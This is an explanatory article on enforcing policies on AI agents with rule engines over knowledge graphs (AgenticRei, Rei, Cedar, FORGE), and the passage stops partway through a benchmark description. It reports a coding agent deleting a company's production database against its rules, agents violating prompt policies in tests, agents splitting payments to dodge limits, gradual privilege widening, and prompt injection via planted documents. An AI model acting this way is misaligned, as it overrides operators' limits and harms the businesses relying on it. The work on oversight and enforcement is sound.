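# Rule engines over knowledge graphs as limits on what AI agents may do, and the traces they leave

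## Agents, knowledge graphs and the point where an action is checked

An AI agent is a language model that chooses its own next steps and acts through software tools, for example to issue a refund, send a message or delete a file. One way to limit an agent is to put a separate program between the model and its tools, called a rule engine or, in the research literature, a symbolic inference engine. The rule engine looks up the relevant laws and company policies in a structured store called a knowledge graph, uses written rules to infer whether the proposed action is allowed, and records its steps in a readable trace. Programs that apply written rules to stored facts go back to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s. Their use as a check on language models is recent, and researchers disagree about how much of the decision to leave to them.

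### From a request to a tool call

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema that formally specifies the tool's arguments. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* includes refunding a lost order among its examples of what a tool might do, and it divides the exchange between application and model into five steps. Suppose a customer writes that a parcel never arrived. The application sends the model the customer's message and the list of tools. The model returns a tool call with the name of the refund tool and arguments such as the order number. The application runs its refund code with those arguments, then sends the result back to the model. The model writes a final reply or makes another call. An agent is this loop, repeated until the model stops calling tools.

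Anthropic's *How tool use works* says that the model "never runs anything on its own". It requests an action, and other software carries it out. For most tools, that software is the developer's own application, so the developer can add a check before the request is executed. For a few, such as web search, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers, and the search has usually finished before the developer's application sees the call. A company that wants to check every action needs to know which of its agent's tools run on Anthropic's servers.

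Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, a survey of agent designs, writes the loop in mathematical form. At step t the agent receives an observation oₜ from its environment and retrieves relevant memory mₜ. It then draws a proposed action from a probability distribution:

ãₜ ~ π(· | oₜ, mₜ)

Here π is the language model. A set of verifiers V checks the proposed action ãₜ, written âₜ ← Validate(V, ãₜ), and only the validated action âₜ is executed. A rule engine over a knowledge graph could serve as V.

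### A rule in the prompt

The easiest way to give an agent a rule is to write it into the prompt, the text the model reads before it acts. In Xu's notation, this puts the rule to the right of the bar, among the things the model's choice depends on. The rule can make a forbidden action much less probable, but it does not reduce the probability to zero, and no software checks the action against the rule before the action runs.

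PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database and backups on April 24, 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, said that a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted everything with one call to the company's cloud provider, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) printed the agent's later explanation, which quoted a standing instruction never to run destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, unless the user explicitly requested them. Crane said that this instruction matched both Cursor's system prompt and his own project's rules, and that both safeguards had failed, according to HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*. Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database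 of company* reported that the company got its data back two days later.

This is one case, told by the injured party, and the agent's "confession" is more generated text, so the account is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. The quoted rule named git commands, but the agent deleted a storage volume through a cloud provider's interface, so a program that enforced the rule as written would have allowed the deletion. Moving a rule out of the prompt keeps the agent from ignoring it but doesn't ensure that the rule covers the case.

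*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested agents more systematically, on airline bookings, in-car assistance and medical records, with the full policy in the prompt and nothing else enforcing it. Depending on the setting, between 20% and 78% of runs broke at least one rule that ordinary software could have checked. The highest figure comes from tasks in which a simulated user tried to provoke a violation. On the airline tasks, replacing GPT-4o with the stronger GPT-5 cut the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20%. Both models are old by now, and current ones probably do better, but these tests can't measure how much better.

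The permission rules in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, by contrast, act as a barrier. According to Anthropic's documentation, the surrounding software, not the model, enforces them, while instructions in the prompt shape only what the model tries to do. A rule that blocks a call does so regardless of how the model came to propose it.

### Triples, rules and inference

For software to check a rule, it needs both the rule and the relevant facts in a form it can process without interpreting prose. A knowledge graph supplies the facts as triples, each made of a subject, a relation and an object. Here is a graph of four triples for a company like PocketOS:

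| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| request-1 | deletes | volume-12 |
| volume-12 | is a | booking database |
| booking database | is a kind of | customer records |
| retention policy | forbids deleting | customer records |

If you draw every subject and object as a dot and every relation as a labelled arrow, the four triples join into one network, because volume-12, booking database and customer records each appear twice. *A Survey on Knowledge Graphs* (2020) gives the usual formal definition of a knowledge graph as G = {E, R, F}, where E is a set of entities, R a set of relations and F a set of facts, each a triple. The graph above has five entities, four relations and four facts.

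"Fact" here means a stored triple, which may be false. If an employee has mislabelled volume-12 as a test database, the engine will apply its rules to the wrong label without raising an error.

Unlike the first row, the third describes how two classes relate rather than any particular volume or request. Such definitions make up the graph's ontology, which sets out its classes, its relations, and which class is part of which. *Uncertainty Management in the Construction of Knowledge Graphs* (2024) notes that an ontology can itself be written as triples inside the graph. *Zero-shot and Few-shot Learning with Knowledge Graphs* (2021) lists the web standards' names for the two most important relations, rdf:type for "is a" and rdfs:subClassOf for "is a kind of".

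A rule is a statement with conditions and a conclusion. Take this one: if request R deletes item V, and V is a C, and C is a kind of D, and policy P forbids deleting D, then R violates P. In symbols:

deletes(R, V) ∧ isA(V, C) ∧ kindOf(C, D) ∧ forbidsDeleting(P, D) → violates(R, P)

The engine looks for values of the letters that make every condition match a stored triple. It finds one set, in which R is request-1, V is volume-12, C is booking database, D is customer records and P is the retention policy. So it adds a fifth triple to the graph, (request-1, violates, retention policy). Adding a fact that follows from stored facts and a rule is called inference. The retention policy does not mention volume-12 or booking databases. If the company creates volume-13 and labels it a booking database, the same rule covers it.

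As written, the rule goes up only one level of the class hierarchy. Real ontologies have many levels, and reasoning programs routinely chain the "is a kind of" links between them. Builders usually write the rules as a logic program or in OWL, the Web Ontology Language, according to *Ontology Reasoning with Deep Neural Networks* (2018).

Researchers have never agreed on whether a knowledge graph must include inference. *Knowledge Graphs* (2020) collects the rival definitions. One common definition requires only a knowledge base structured as a graph, while another requires a reasoner that derives new knowledge. A product sold as a "knowledge graph" may therefore have no rule engine. It is clearer to use "knowledge graph" for the store and "rule engine" for the program that reasons over it.

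The simplest search indexes, by contrast, map words to the documents that contain them. A search for "delete booking database" might miss the retention policy, which mentions only customer records. Newer indexes match by similarity of meaning and are more likely to find the policy, but they still return a passage for somebody to read.

A graph can do this kind of fetching too. *Knowledge Graph Representations for LLM-Based Policy Compliance Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that builds a graph from AI governance documents and uses it to find policy text for a language model. Access to the graph improved the answers of all five models tested. In that system the model reads the text and draws the conclusion, whereas in the volume-12 case the engine drew it. The same triples could serve either purpose, so a product description that mentions a "knowledge graph" doesn't establish whether a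 model or an engine reaches the verdict.

### Intercept, look up, infer, allow or block

Suppose an agent at the car rental company makes a tool call to delete volume-12. In a checked system, a piece of software in the application, called the enforcement point, holds the call before it reaches the cloud provider. A translation step turns the call into triples, in this case the first row of the table. The engine looks up the other rows in the stored graph, applies its rules and returns a verdict. If the verdict is "allow", the enforcement point runs the call. If it is "block", the enforcement point discards the call and sends the model the reason, and the model can then try something else or ask the user.

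The rule engine decides whether an action is allowed, and separate software enforces the decision. In XACML, an access-control standard older than language models, these two parts are called the "policy decision point" and the "policy enforcement point". *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) builds on that pattern in its prototype, AgenticRei. The separation lets a company change its policy without touching the code that intercepts calls. It also lets a single engine rule on both tool calls and messages between agents, as AgenticRei's does.

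The two components also fail in different ways. The engine can return the wrong verdict because a fact is missing or a rule is badly drafted. The enforcement point can fail because an action bypasses it. If the agent also has a command line, it may be able to delete the volume from there without calling the deletion tool, and the engine would never check the deletion, even if its facts and rules were correct. Security engineers use the term "complete mediation" for the condition that every relevant action passes through the enforcement point.

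A permission check also differs from the schema check that most agent software already performs. The schema check tests whether the tool exists and whether the arguments have the right type, so a well-formed call to delete volume-12 passes whether or not the deletion is permitted. Xu describes designs in which a proposed action must pass both checks. In Xu's account, a read-only query may run with little checking, while a payment or another irreversible step warrants more verification or a person's confirmation.

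The engine may also find no rule that applies. Without the third row of the table, for example, the rule no longer applies to request-1, because nothing connects booking databases to customer records. If the system allows whatever no rule forbids, the deletion goes ahead. Under default deny, the system blocks an action unless some rule allows it, so a gap in the graph leads to a blocked request instead of a deleted database.

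### Two senses of "decision boundary"

Writers on these systems sometimes say that the rules set the agent's decision boundary, which is easy to confuse with the term's meaning in machine learning. A trained classifier, such as a spam filter, sorts inputs into classes, and its decision boundary is the surface in the space of possible inputs where its answer changes from one class to another. The classifier learns this boundary from examples. Nobody writes it down, and it can be hard to know in advance which side an input unlike those examples will fall on.

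In a rule engine, the decision boundary separates the actions the rules allow from those they block. People write the rules, and anyone who wants to know why request-1 was blocked can look up the rule and the four triples. The boundary also depends on the facts, as the missing third row showed. Hong and colleagues similarly distinguish inductive guardrails, which rely on a model's judgement, from deductive ones, which follow by logic from a stated rule. Claude Code has both kinds at the point where it checks an action. People set permission rules, and in an automatic mode a classifier reviews actions in the user's place.

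A written boundary can also depend on a learned one. The second row of the table records that volume-12 is a booking database. That is fine if an administrator entered it, but if a classifier inferred it from the volume's contents, the rule still applies exactly, but to a classification that may be wrong.

### Who should decide

Systems differ in whether the rule engine or the language model decides. The strictest design, used in AgenticRei, has the rule engine decide from a policy graph (a knowledge graph that holds rules about conduct, their sources and their order of precedence), and the language model has no part in the verdict. In the opposite design, the language model decides and uses the graph, or the statutes themselves, as a reference, much as the model in *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) consults statutes on demand while it works through questions such as tax liability.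 Other designs fall in between, with rules producing the verdict but a model judging some of the facts they apply to, such as whether a customer's message amounts to a request for a refund.

Part of the disagreement is about whether the trace counts as an explanation. For request-1, the engine can store four triples and a rule, which fully account for how it reached its verdict but not for why the agent wanted to delete the volume. A language model can give reasons for its verdict in fluent prose, but the PocketOS agent did too, so fluent reasons don't guarantee a sound decision.

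The rules may also fail to match their source. Someone had to turn a retention policy into a single relation called "forbids deleting", though the policy is probably several pages long and has exceptions for customers who ask for their data to be erased. A model that reads the policy directly avoids that translation but could misread the text each time.

A rule engine of this kind is guaranteed to return the same verdict for the same rules and facts, whereas a model that samples its answers may return different ones. But the guarantee covers only the rules as written, the facts as stored, and the actions that reach the enforcement point.

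## Letting the rule engine decide: a policy graph outside the language model

In the strictest design, the language model proposes actions and the rule engine alone decides whether they run. Joshi and colleagues, who built AgenticRei at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) and MIT, note that a model's reasoning varies from one run to the next, so its interpretation of a policy will vary too. They cite A2AS, an industry security framework that puts policies mainly into the model's context. Its designers concede that a model may misread such policies or comply only in part, which they call "security reasoning drift".

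Moving the decision out of the model doesn't make the model harder to fool. Someone who plants instructions in a web page may still get an agent to attempt a forbidden payment, but the payment won't run. Joshi and colleagues compare this to an operating system kernel, which can't keep a user from being tricked into running a malicious program but does limit what the program can do.

They say industry and government already agree on where to check an action. Microsoft and Cisco have released tools that apply policy at the moment an agent acts, and a joint advisory from the US agencies CISA and NSA and their foreign counterparts recommends evaluating policy at every call, not only at startup. They object to the languages companies use to write these policies. Most of these languages can express "allowed" and "not allowed", but a real policy also imposes duties, waives them in special cases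 and ranks rules that contradict each other. For example, a compliance officer may be allowed to read a regulated dataset but have to log the access within 60 seconds.

### Extract, evaluate, apply

AgenticRei handles every proposed action in three steps. First, a component at the enforcement point intercepts the tool call, or the message to another agent, and turns it into a triple of subject, action and resource, such as (payments agent, execute payment, payment-1). The agent software has already checked the call against the tool's schema, so the component works on typed arguments rather than the model's prose. The component also collects any credentials that come with the request, such as a treasury statement approving a payment. It discards those whose issuer the policy doesn't name as trusted, so an agent gains nothing by merely claiming to be a compliance officer.

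In the second step, the engine queries the policy graph and returns one of three verdicts. PERMIT means a rule allows the action, and the verdict includes any duties attached to the permission. PROHIBIT means a rule forbids the action. DEFAULT-DENY means the engine found no rule allowing the action or had an internal failure, such as a timeout or a software exception, so when the engine goes down, every action that depends on it stops.

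Cedar, a policy language developed at Amazon, takes the opposite approach when a single policy produces an error. Its engine skips that policy and decides on the rest. To justify this, Cedar's documentation gives the example of an application that works well under 100 policies and would suddenly refuse every request because the 101st contains a mistake. But the skipped policy may be a ban. A payment that it would have blocked then goes through if another policy permits it, unless the application reads the error report and overrules the decision. For an agent that can move money or delete records, AgenticRei's choice seems safer, though it gives the operator a strong reason to test policies before loading them.

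In the third step, the enforcement software runs or withholds the call. After a PERMIT, it also adds the text of any duties to the result the agent receives.

### Permissions, prohibitions, duties and waivers

AgenticRei's rule language, Rei, is much older than language-model agents. Kagal, Finin and Joshi, in *A Policy Language for a Pervasive Computing Environment*, designed it in 2003 for buildings where visitors with handheld devices would use whatever printers, lamps and coffee machines were nearby. Nobody could list all those visitors in advance, so Rei's rules refer to what someone is and not only to who they are. In the original notation, a rule that lets every UMBC employee use a printer looks like this:

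has(X, right(print, employee(X, UMBC)))

X stands for anyone who meets the condition. Such a variable suits a company that keeps adding agents, because a rule about "payments agents" also covers those added later.

Rei is a deontic language, meaning that its basic concepts are what someone may, must not and must do. A permission (a "right" in the 2003 paper) allows an action, and a prohibition forbids one. An obligation requires an action, and a dispensation releases someone from an obligation. The 2003 paper gives the example of a divorced man who has to pay alimony until his former wife remarries. Unlike a permission, a dispensation only removes a duty and doesn't allow anything that was forbidden before.

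In Kagal's *Rei Ontology Specifications, Ver 2.0*, a permission can also have a property called "provision", which holds an obligation that becomes active only once someone has used the permission. One of AgenticRei's example policies lets an agent install software on a managed computer and then requires it to notify the chief information security officer. A component called the ObligationManager registers this obligation with a deadline and raises an alert if the deadline passes. It can't make the agent send the notice, and the software is already installed when the alert is raised.

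Rules written by different departments will sometimes contradict each other, and Rei has several ways to resolve these conflicts. A policy author can rank one named rule above another, or one whole policy above another, such as federal policy above state policy. The author can also make prohibitions always override permissions, or the reverse, and another setting determines which of these methods the engine tries first. For actions that no rule mentions, Kagal offers three defaults: forbid them, allow them, or assume nothing and require explicit rules for both permission and prohibition. AgenticRei's examples all use the first, known as default deny.

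Joshi and colleagues illustrate the ranking with data exports. A company-wide rule forbids agents to export any regulated dataset. A second rule permits the export if the agent presents a credential from a compliance authority named in the policy, and a third ranks the permission above the ban. Because the ranking is an entry in the graph, someone can look it up, and a higher authority can in principle control who changes it.

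They want that control because of what they call "authority creep". A bank might introduce an agent that only advises, then drop a confirmation step, then raise the sum it may transfer without approval, until the agent has the powers of a high-risk system while the bank still supervises it as a cautious pilot project. If the limit is part of the policy, raising it means changing the policy, and someone has to answer for the change. AgenticRei doesn't yet enforce this. They say a protocol that lets a subordinate office add rules without overriding those of its parent is still an open problem.

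### One ban for every kind of health record

AgenticRei's example policy forbids agents to read anything in the class "protected health information". A separate ontology records that a patient treatment plan is a kind of protected health information, so the ban applies to treatment plans, just as the retention policy applied to volume-12. Hospitals keep creating new types of record, so a policy that listed the forbidden ones by name would soon be out of date. With the class-based policy, if the hospital starts storing genetic test results, an administrator only has to add one triple that places them under the same class.

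All this depends on the record having the right type. Suppose the hospital's document system labels a treatment plan only as "PDF". The ban then doesn't match. If no rule allows agents to read PDFs, default deny still blocks the request. But if a rule allows it so that agents can summarise brochures and invoices, the agent can read the treatment plan too.

The published example doesn't test this case. Its policy contains the ban but no permissions, so under default deny it would block every action, banned or not. Subclass reasoning affects the outcome only when a policy grants a broad permission and a ban makes an exception to it. In that situation, a missing label lets the agent do something the ban was meant to prevent.

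The arrangement also gives power to whoever maintains the ontology. Extending the ontology extends the policy, which Joshi and colleagues present as an advantage. But someone who deletes the link between treatment plans and protected health information lifts the ban on treatment plans without changing any rule. A company that requires approval for policy changes would need to require it for ontology changes too.

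### Three payments

The following example is invented, though it borrows its outline from a payments policy in the AgenticRei paper and adds the permission for ordinary payments which that policy lacks. A company lets its agent make ordinary payments. The agent may not pay 50,000 dollars or more without approval from the treasury, and it must report large payments that the treasury has approved. Written as rules, with P for a payment and X for its amount in dollars, the policy looks like this:

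| Name | Rule |
|---|---|
| Large size | amount(P, X) ∧ X ≥ 50,000 → isA(P, large payment) |
| Ordinary size | amount(P, X) ∧ X < 50,000 → isA(P, ordinary payment) |
| Ordinary permission | isA(P, ordinary payment) → permitted(P) |
| Large-payment ban | isA(P, large payment) → forbidden(P) |
| Treasury exception | isA(P, large payment) ∧ approvedBy(P, treasury) → permitted(P) ∧ mustReport(P) |
| Priority | The treasury exception overrides the large-payment ban |

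The first example is a payment of 60,000 dollars without approval. Since 60,000 is at least 50,000, the engine derives that this is a large payment and, from the ban, that it is forbidden. The treasury exception needs an approvedBy triple, which the graph doesn't contain, so nothing permits the payment and the verdict is PROHIBIT.

Now the agent proposes the same payment with a treasury credential, and the extraction step adds the approvedBy triple. The engine again derives that the payment is large and forbidden, but the exception also matches, so the engine derives that the payment is permitted and that the agent must report it. The graph now holds contradictory conclusions. The priority rule favours the exception, so the verdict is PERMIT with a duty to report.

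A payment of 9,000 dollars is ordinary, so the ordinary permission applies, the ban doesn't, and the verdict is PERMIT with no duty attached.

If the amount is missing from the call, neither size rule matches. The payment then belongs to no class, so no rule permits or forbids it, and the engine returns DEFAULT-DENY. The company could also add a dispensation that waives the report for payments to its own subsidiaries, and a priority rule ranking the waiver above the duty. An approved payment of 60,000 dollars to a subsidiary would then go through without a report. The ban would still block an unapproved one, because the dispensation removes only the duty to report.

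Here the engine compares the amount with 50,000. In the AgenticRei paper's version, the extraction step makes that comparison and attaches the type "high-value transaction" before the engine runs. Someone could then raise the limit by editing the extraction step, without changing the policy. AgenticRei is meant to rule out this sort of quiet relaxation.

### Applying rules until nothing new appears

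In each of these cases the engine worked forwards, from the facts to whatever follows from them. Forward inference is a loop. The engine tries every rule against every stored fact, adds the conclusions to the store, and tries all the rules again, because a new fact may satisfy a condition that nothing satisfied before. It stops when a full round adds nothing. If F₀ is the set of facts at the start and T(F) the set of conclusions that the rules yield from a set F in one round, then

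Fₖ₊₁ = Fₖ ∪ T(Fₖ)

and the engine stops as soon as Fₖ₊₁ = Fₖ. For the approved payment of 60,000 dollars, the first round adds that the payment is large. The second adds that it is forbidden, that it is permitted and that the agent must report it. The third adds nothing.

The loop always ends if the rules can only recombine names already in the graph. With n names and r relations there are at most r × n² different triples, so the engine eventually runs out of new ones. Datalog, a rule language first built for databases, restricts its rules in this way, so every query over a finite set of facts terminates.

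The engine has to finish the inference loop before it can apply default deny, settle conflicts by priority and return a verdict. Until then, a missing permission may only mean that the engine hasn't derived it yet, and a ban that stands after the second round might lose to an exception that appears in the third. The first Rei engine used Prolog, a logic-programming language that works in the other direction. It starts from the question, such as whether John may print, and searches backwards for facts that would establish the answer.

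Working forwards has the advantage that much of the inference doesn't depend on any particular request. Suppose an ontology stores three links: a childhood leukaemia record is a kind of paediatric oncology record, which is a kind of health record, which is a kind of protected health information. One rule is enough to chain them:

kindOf(A, B) ∧ kindOf(B, C) → kindOf(A, C)

The first round adds that leukaemia records are health records and that paediatric oncology records are protected health information. The second adds that leukaemia records are protected health information, and the third adds nothing. These three triples hold for any agent and any file requested, so the engine can derive and store them once, when it loads the policy. When an agent later asks for a leukaemia record, the engine only has to look up one stored triple. The amount of a payment, by contrast, arrives with the request,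 so the engine can't derive anything that depends on it until then.

AgenticRei does its precomputing in RDFox, a commercial knowledge graph system. On a single machine, Joshi and colleagues measured under 10 milliseconds for a complete check, which includes a query for prohibitions, one for permissions and a lookup of any duties. RDFox itself needed less than a millisecond, and passing the request between programs over HTTP took the rest. A language model usually takes far longer than that to write the tool call, so a user would hardly notice the check. But the team calls the measurements preliminary and doesn't give the number of rules or simultaneous requests. The ontologies printed in the paper are small illustrative fragments that stand in for production ones such as the medical vocabulary SNOMED CT.

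### How much is new

Joshi and colleagues claim that existing policy languages can't express most of this. They name XACML, an older access-control standard; Cedar; Rego, the language of the widely used engine Open Policy Agent; and ODRL, a web standard for the terms of use for digital content. The documentation of these languages partly supports their claim.

The abstract by Joshi and colleagues lists XACML among the languages that cover only permission and prohibition, but OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) also has strict obligations. The enforcement point may grant access only if it understands the attached obligations and "can and will discharge" them. Joshi and colleagues later mention these obligations and object that XACML never tracks whether anyone fulfilled them. The objection is fair. The standard also doesn't define the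 actions, so whoever writes the policy and whoever builds the enforcement point have to agree on what "notify" means. XACML is still the more cautious design in one respect, because it gives the duty to the enforcement software. AgenticRei hands it as text to the agent, and so to the language model that the design was meant to avoid relying on. The enforcement software is the better place for a duty as mechanical as logging an access.

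Cedar returns only Allow or Deny plus diagnostics, so its response can't include a duty. Rego has no special construct for duties, but according to Open Policy Agent, a decision can be any structured data. A Rego policy could therefore return "allow, and notify the security officer". The company would have to write its own software to act on the duty and track it, as AgenticRei's ObligationManager does.

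ODRL has duties too, but a user must fulfil them before using the permission, as when a customer pays for a film and then watches it (Salas, Pareti and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluation and Comparison Semantics for ODRL*). In Rei, a provision is fulfilled after the permitted action, which suits a report that falls due after a payment. ODRL also lacks a settled meaning that software could enforce. In August 2025 its official semantics was still a draft written in ordinary language, and *ODRL Policy Comparison Through Normalisation* (Salas, Pareti and Konstantinidis, 2026) found that tools and research papers still interpreted ODRL in noticeably different ways. This supports the criticism in the AgenticRei paper that ODRL has no model of enforcement.

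The languages differ most in how they resolve conflicts between rules. In Cedar, a ban always overrides a permission. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, reports that it has used automated reasoning to prove this, that Cedar denies requests by default, and that the order of policies never matters. A treasury exception therefore can't override a ban in Cedar, but the company can write the exception into the ban. An example policy in Cedar's documentation forbids users to view photos tagged as private unless they own them. A rule that forbids payments of 50,000 dollars or more unless the treasury has approved them has the same form. It would give the same three verdicts as above, but would not include the duty to report.

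In Rei, another department can later add an exception to a ban by writing a new permission and a priority rule, whereas in Cedar somebody has to edit the ban itself. Cedar's designers count this as a benefit, because a reader can understand a ban without knowing every present and future permission. In Rei, a reader has to find every rule ranked above a ban to be sure what it still forbids. That is a drawback in a system meant to restrain agents, and Joshi and colleagues don't discuss it. XACML lets the policy's author choose how to resolve conflicts, using a method such as "deny overrides", "permit overrides" or "first applicable", or defining a new one.

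The weakest part of the paper's comparison is its claim that someone writing in Rego or Cedar must list every concrete type of record or maintain a separate list. Rego has a built-in function that finds everything reachable from a starting point in a graph, according to Open Policy Agent's *Graphs*. Given the ontology as data, a Rego rule can therefore follow the links from "leukaemia record" up to "protected health information". Styra, the company that started Open Policy Agent, documents this technique for folders nested to any depth, but warns of poor performance on large sets of relationships. Cedar can test whether a resource belongs to a group, so a hospital could forbid agents to read anything in a group of health records. XACML leaves resource hierarchies to optional add-ons.

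AgenticRei's advantages are therefore mostly convenience and speed. It accepts ontologies in the format hospitals and banks already publish them in, and it works out the consequences in advance. The simpler languages are enough for a company that only wants to stop its agent from making large payments, and at least one of them is on the market for that purpose. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes Cedar rules in Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents. The rules' conditions can refer to the arguments of a tool call, which would include the amount of a payment, and the platform denies any action that no policy permits.

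### A prototype and five examples

The evidence for AgenticRei is a prototype and five example policies. The prototype handles all four kinds of rule, priorities and subclasses, but it only simulates the credential check. It compares the issuer's name with the one in the policy and doesn't verify a cryptographic signature, so a request with a forged issuer name would pass the check. Work to connect the prototype to the software companies use to run agents is still in progress.

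Joshi and colleagues report no benchmark comparing agents with and without the engine, so nobody knows how many harmful actions it would stop, how many legitimate ones it would block, or how often a blocked agent would still finish its work. They argue that prompt injection benchmarks measure a different thing, a model's resistance to manipulation. That is true, but it doesn't justify leaving the number of wrongly blocked actions unmeasured. They also acknowledge that writing policies in Rei takes experts in both governance and logic, and that Rei lacks a tool for finding contradictions before a policy goes live.

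AgenticRei also evaluates each action on its own. Under the invented payments policy, an agent that needs approval to send 60,000 dollars can send 30,000 dollars twice without it. A rule would have to take account of the first payment to stop the second.

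## Rules that look at the agent's history, and what enforcement did in tests

Under the invented payments policy, an agent that owes a supplier 54,000 dollars can avoid needing approval by sending six payments of 9,000. This can happen even if nobody intends it. If the engine refuses a single payment of 54,000 and returns the reason, the model may split the sum to finish its task.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) calls a violation "cumulative" if you can recognise it only by relating the proposed action to earlier events. A payment to a forbidden account, by contrast, is a "local" violation, since the call itself contains the evidence. Highlighting the destination of a transfer is enough to show a human approver the local violation, but it won't help an employee who approves the sixth payment without knowing about the first five.

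### A running total

To stop the sixth payment, the engine needs a stored record of the first five and a rule that adds them up. Suppose the enforcement point records the payee, amount and date of every payment it lets through. Let T be the total already sent to supplier S today, or 0 if there were no payments. The two size rules then become:

amount(P, X) ∧ payee(P, S) ∧ paidToday(S, T) ∧ T + X ≥ 50,000 → isA(P, large payment)

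amount(P, X) ∧ payee(P, S) ∧ paidToday(S, T) ∧ T + X < 50,000 → isA(P, ordinary payment)

Before the sixth payment, T is 45,000. Adding 9,000 gives 54,000, so the engine classes the payment as large and the ban applies. The company has to rewrite both rules. If it rewrote only the first, the sixth payment would count as both large and ordinary, so the policy would forbid and permit it, and it has no priority rule to settle the conflict.

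*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes a smaller case in which an agent makes three purchases of 90 dollars. Each is within a limit of 100 dollars per purchase, but together they exceed a daily limit of 250. Besides keeping a running total, the paper says, the software has to assign each event to whatever the limit applies to, which can be harder. If a supplier has two bank accounts and the record lists them as two payees, each account gets its own total and the agent can send almost twice the limit.

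The agent must also be unable to change the record. In the design in *Bounded Agents* (2026), the surrounding infrastructure stores the history, so nothing the model writes can reset or forge it. The history contains only the types of action and their order, so a rule could forbid sending an email after reading the customer database, but it could not depend on amounts. The history also covers only one session, so an agent that starts a new session begins with an empty record.

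*Bounded Agents* assumes that the system admits actions one at a time. Otherwise, if the agent submitted all six payments together and the engine checked them in parallel, every check would read T as 0 and permit the payment.

Sums go slightly beyond pure Datalog, whose rules can only recombine names already in the graph, and the total of 54,000 wasn't in the graph. Many Datalog engines add sums as an extension, usually with the restriction that a total may not depend on itself.

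Some gradual harms have no obvious quantity for a rule to add up. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) mentions an agent that weakens a system's configuration bit by bit or widens its own privileges in several steps. Detecting such changes may require statistical methods, which would bring back some of the uncertainty a rule engine is meant to remove.

### A graph of events

Other rules depend on where information came from. A company may let its agent read outside documents, open internal files and send email. But it may forbid the agent from emailing internal data to an outsider after an outside document has influenced it, because someone could have planted instructions in that document.

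Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) describe a system for rules of this kind in *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*. They called it PCAS in the first version of the paper (February 2026), which is the name Hong and colleagues use. They call it FORGE in the current version.

FORGE records every message, tool call and tool result as an event and links it to the earlier events it may depend on. It links each message the model writes to everything in the history that the model received, whether or not the model used it. Some of these links will be superfluous and can lead the engine to block a harmless action. Palumbo and colleagues accept this because a missing link could hide the document that a rule is about.

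A chronological log, though simpler, fails when several agents work at once. A supervisor might approve one agent's access to medical records a minute before a second agent asks for the same records. The log would list the approval before the second request, but the event graph would not link the two, because the second agent never received the approval.

Here is a simplified version of their main example:

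| Event | What happened | May depend on |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | A tool returned a document written by an outside vendor | |
| e2 | A tool returned an internal file, which the agent had requested after reading the document | e1 |
| e3 | The agent proposed an email to an outside address | e2 |

Five rules cover it. "Tainted" means that untrusted content may have influenced an event.

untrustedInput(E) → tainted(E)

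dependsOn(E, D) ∧ tainted(D) → tainted(E)

sensitiveInput(E) → hasSecret(E)

dependsOn(E, D) ∧ hasSecret(D) → hasSecret(E)

externalSend(A) ∧ tainted(A) ∧ hasSecret(A) → deny(A)

The second and fourth rules are recursive, meaning their conclusions can satisfy their own conditions in a later round. In the first round, the engine labels the vendor's document as tainted and the internal file as secret. In the second, the tainted label passes to the file and the secret label to the email. In the third, the tainted label also passes to the email, and in the fourth, the engine derives that it must deny the email. The same five rules are enough for any number of steps between the document and the email.

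The engine doesn't need to determine whether the document contained planted instructions, and it would block the email even if the document were harmless. It would have allowed the email if the agent had sent it before opening the internal file.

Palumbo and colleagues say that existing policy languages fall short here. Cedar can't search a graph, and Rego has built-in graph functions but doesn't let policy writers define recursive rules. Rego's built-in search is enough for this example, though, because a rule could check whether a chain of links leads to the email from any untrusted event, and whether another leads there from any sensitive event. It may not be enough for more elaborate conditions. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) also runs Datalog rules over the record of an agent's actions, but it attaches a probability to each initial fact, whereas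 in FORGE a fact is either true or false.

In a demonstration with a coding agent, FORGE withheld the command that publishes code until a security scanner had passed every edit. The scan had to depend on the edit, so the agent couldn't satisfy the rule by running the scanner first and editing afterwards. The agent wrote a database query with a security hole and tried to publish it, but FORGE blocked the attempt. The agent then ran the scanner, which found the hole, and the agent fixed it and published the code.

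A second rule in that demonstration has the same form as the payments rule. It adds up the lines in all edits that the scanner hasn't yet passed and blocks further editing once the total exceeds 1,000. FORGE can therefore enforce a limit on a total that builds up over many actions. For a daily limit, the policy's author would have to handle the timestamps by hand, because FORGE's rule language has no built-in notion of time.

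### From interception to verdict

FORGE wraps the functions an agent framework uses to run its tools, and two common libraries for sending web requests, so that a tool's own code can't easily bypass the check. When the agent proposes an action, the wrapper suspends the call and identifies the message that led to it.

The engine works on its own copy of the event graph, which may lag behind. FORGE waits until the copy contains everything the action may depend on. Without this step, the engine could check the email in the example before the internal file appeared in its copy.

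FORGE then gathers facts about the action and its arguments, who is acting, and what the event graph contains. It establishes who is acting by verifying a certificate, a login token or an API key, whereas the AgenticRei prototype only compares names. As in Cedar, a denial blocks the action even if another rule allows it. If the rules yield only a permission, the call goes ahead. If they yield neither, FORGE applies a preset default.

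After a denial, the agent receives the reason and usually a suggestion. When FORGE blocked emails in one test, it sent the agent a message that the action depended on both outside content and sensitive data and that it should not email external addresses. The model decides what to do next, so how well it recovers affects the results of every test below.

### Customer service and drug safety

The first test used τ²-Bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer and the agent handles the request under a long written company policy. Palumbo and colleagues ran all 50 airline tasks and all 114 retail tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. They ran each task four times per model with FORGE and four times without it, for 1,968 trials in each condition. The agents had the written policy in their prompt in both conditions.

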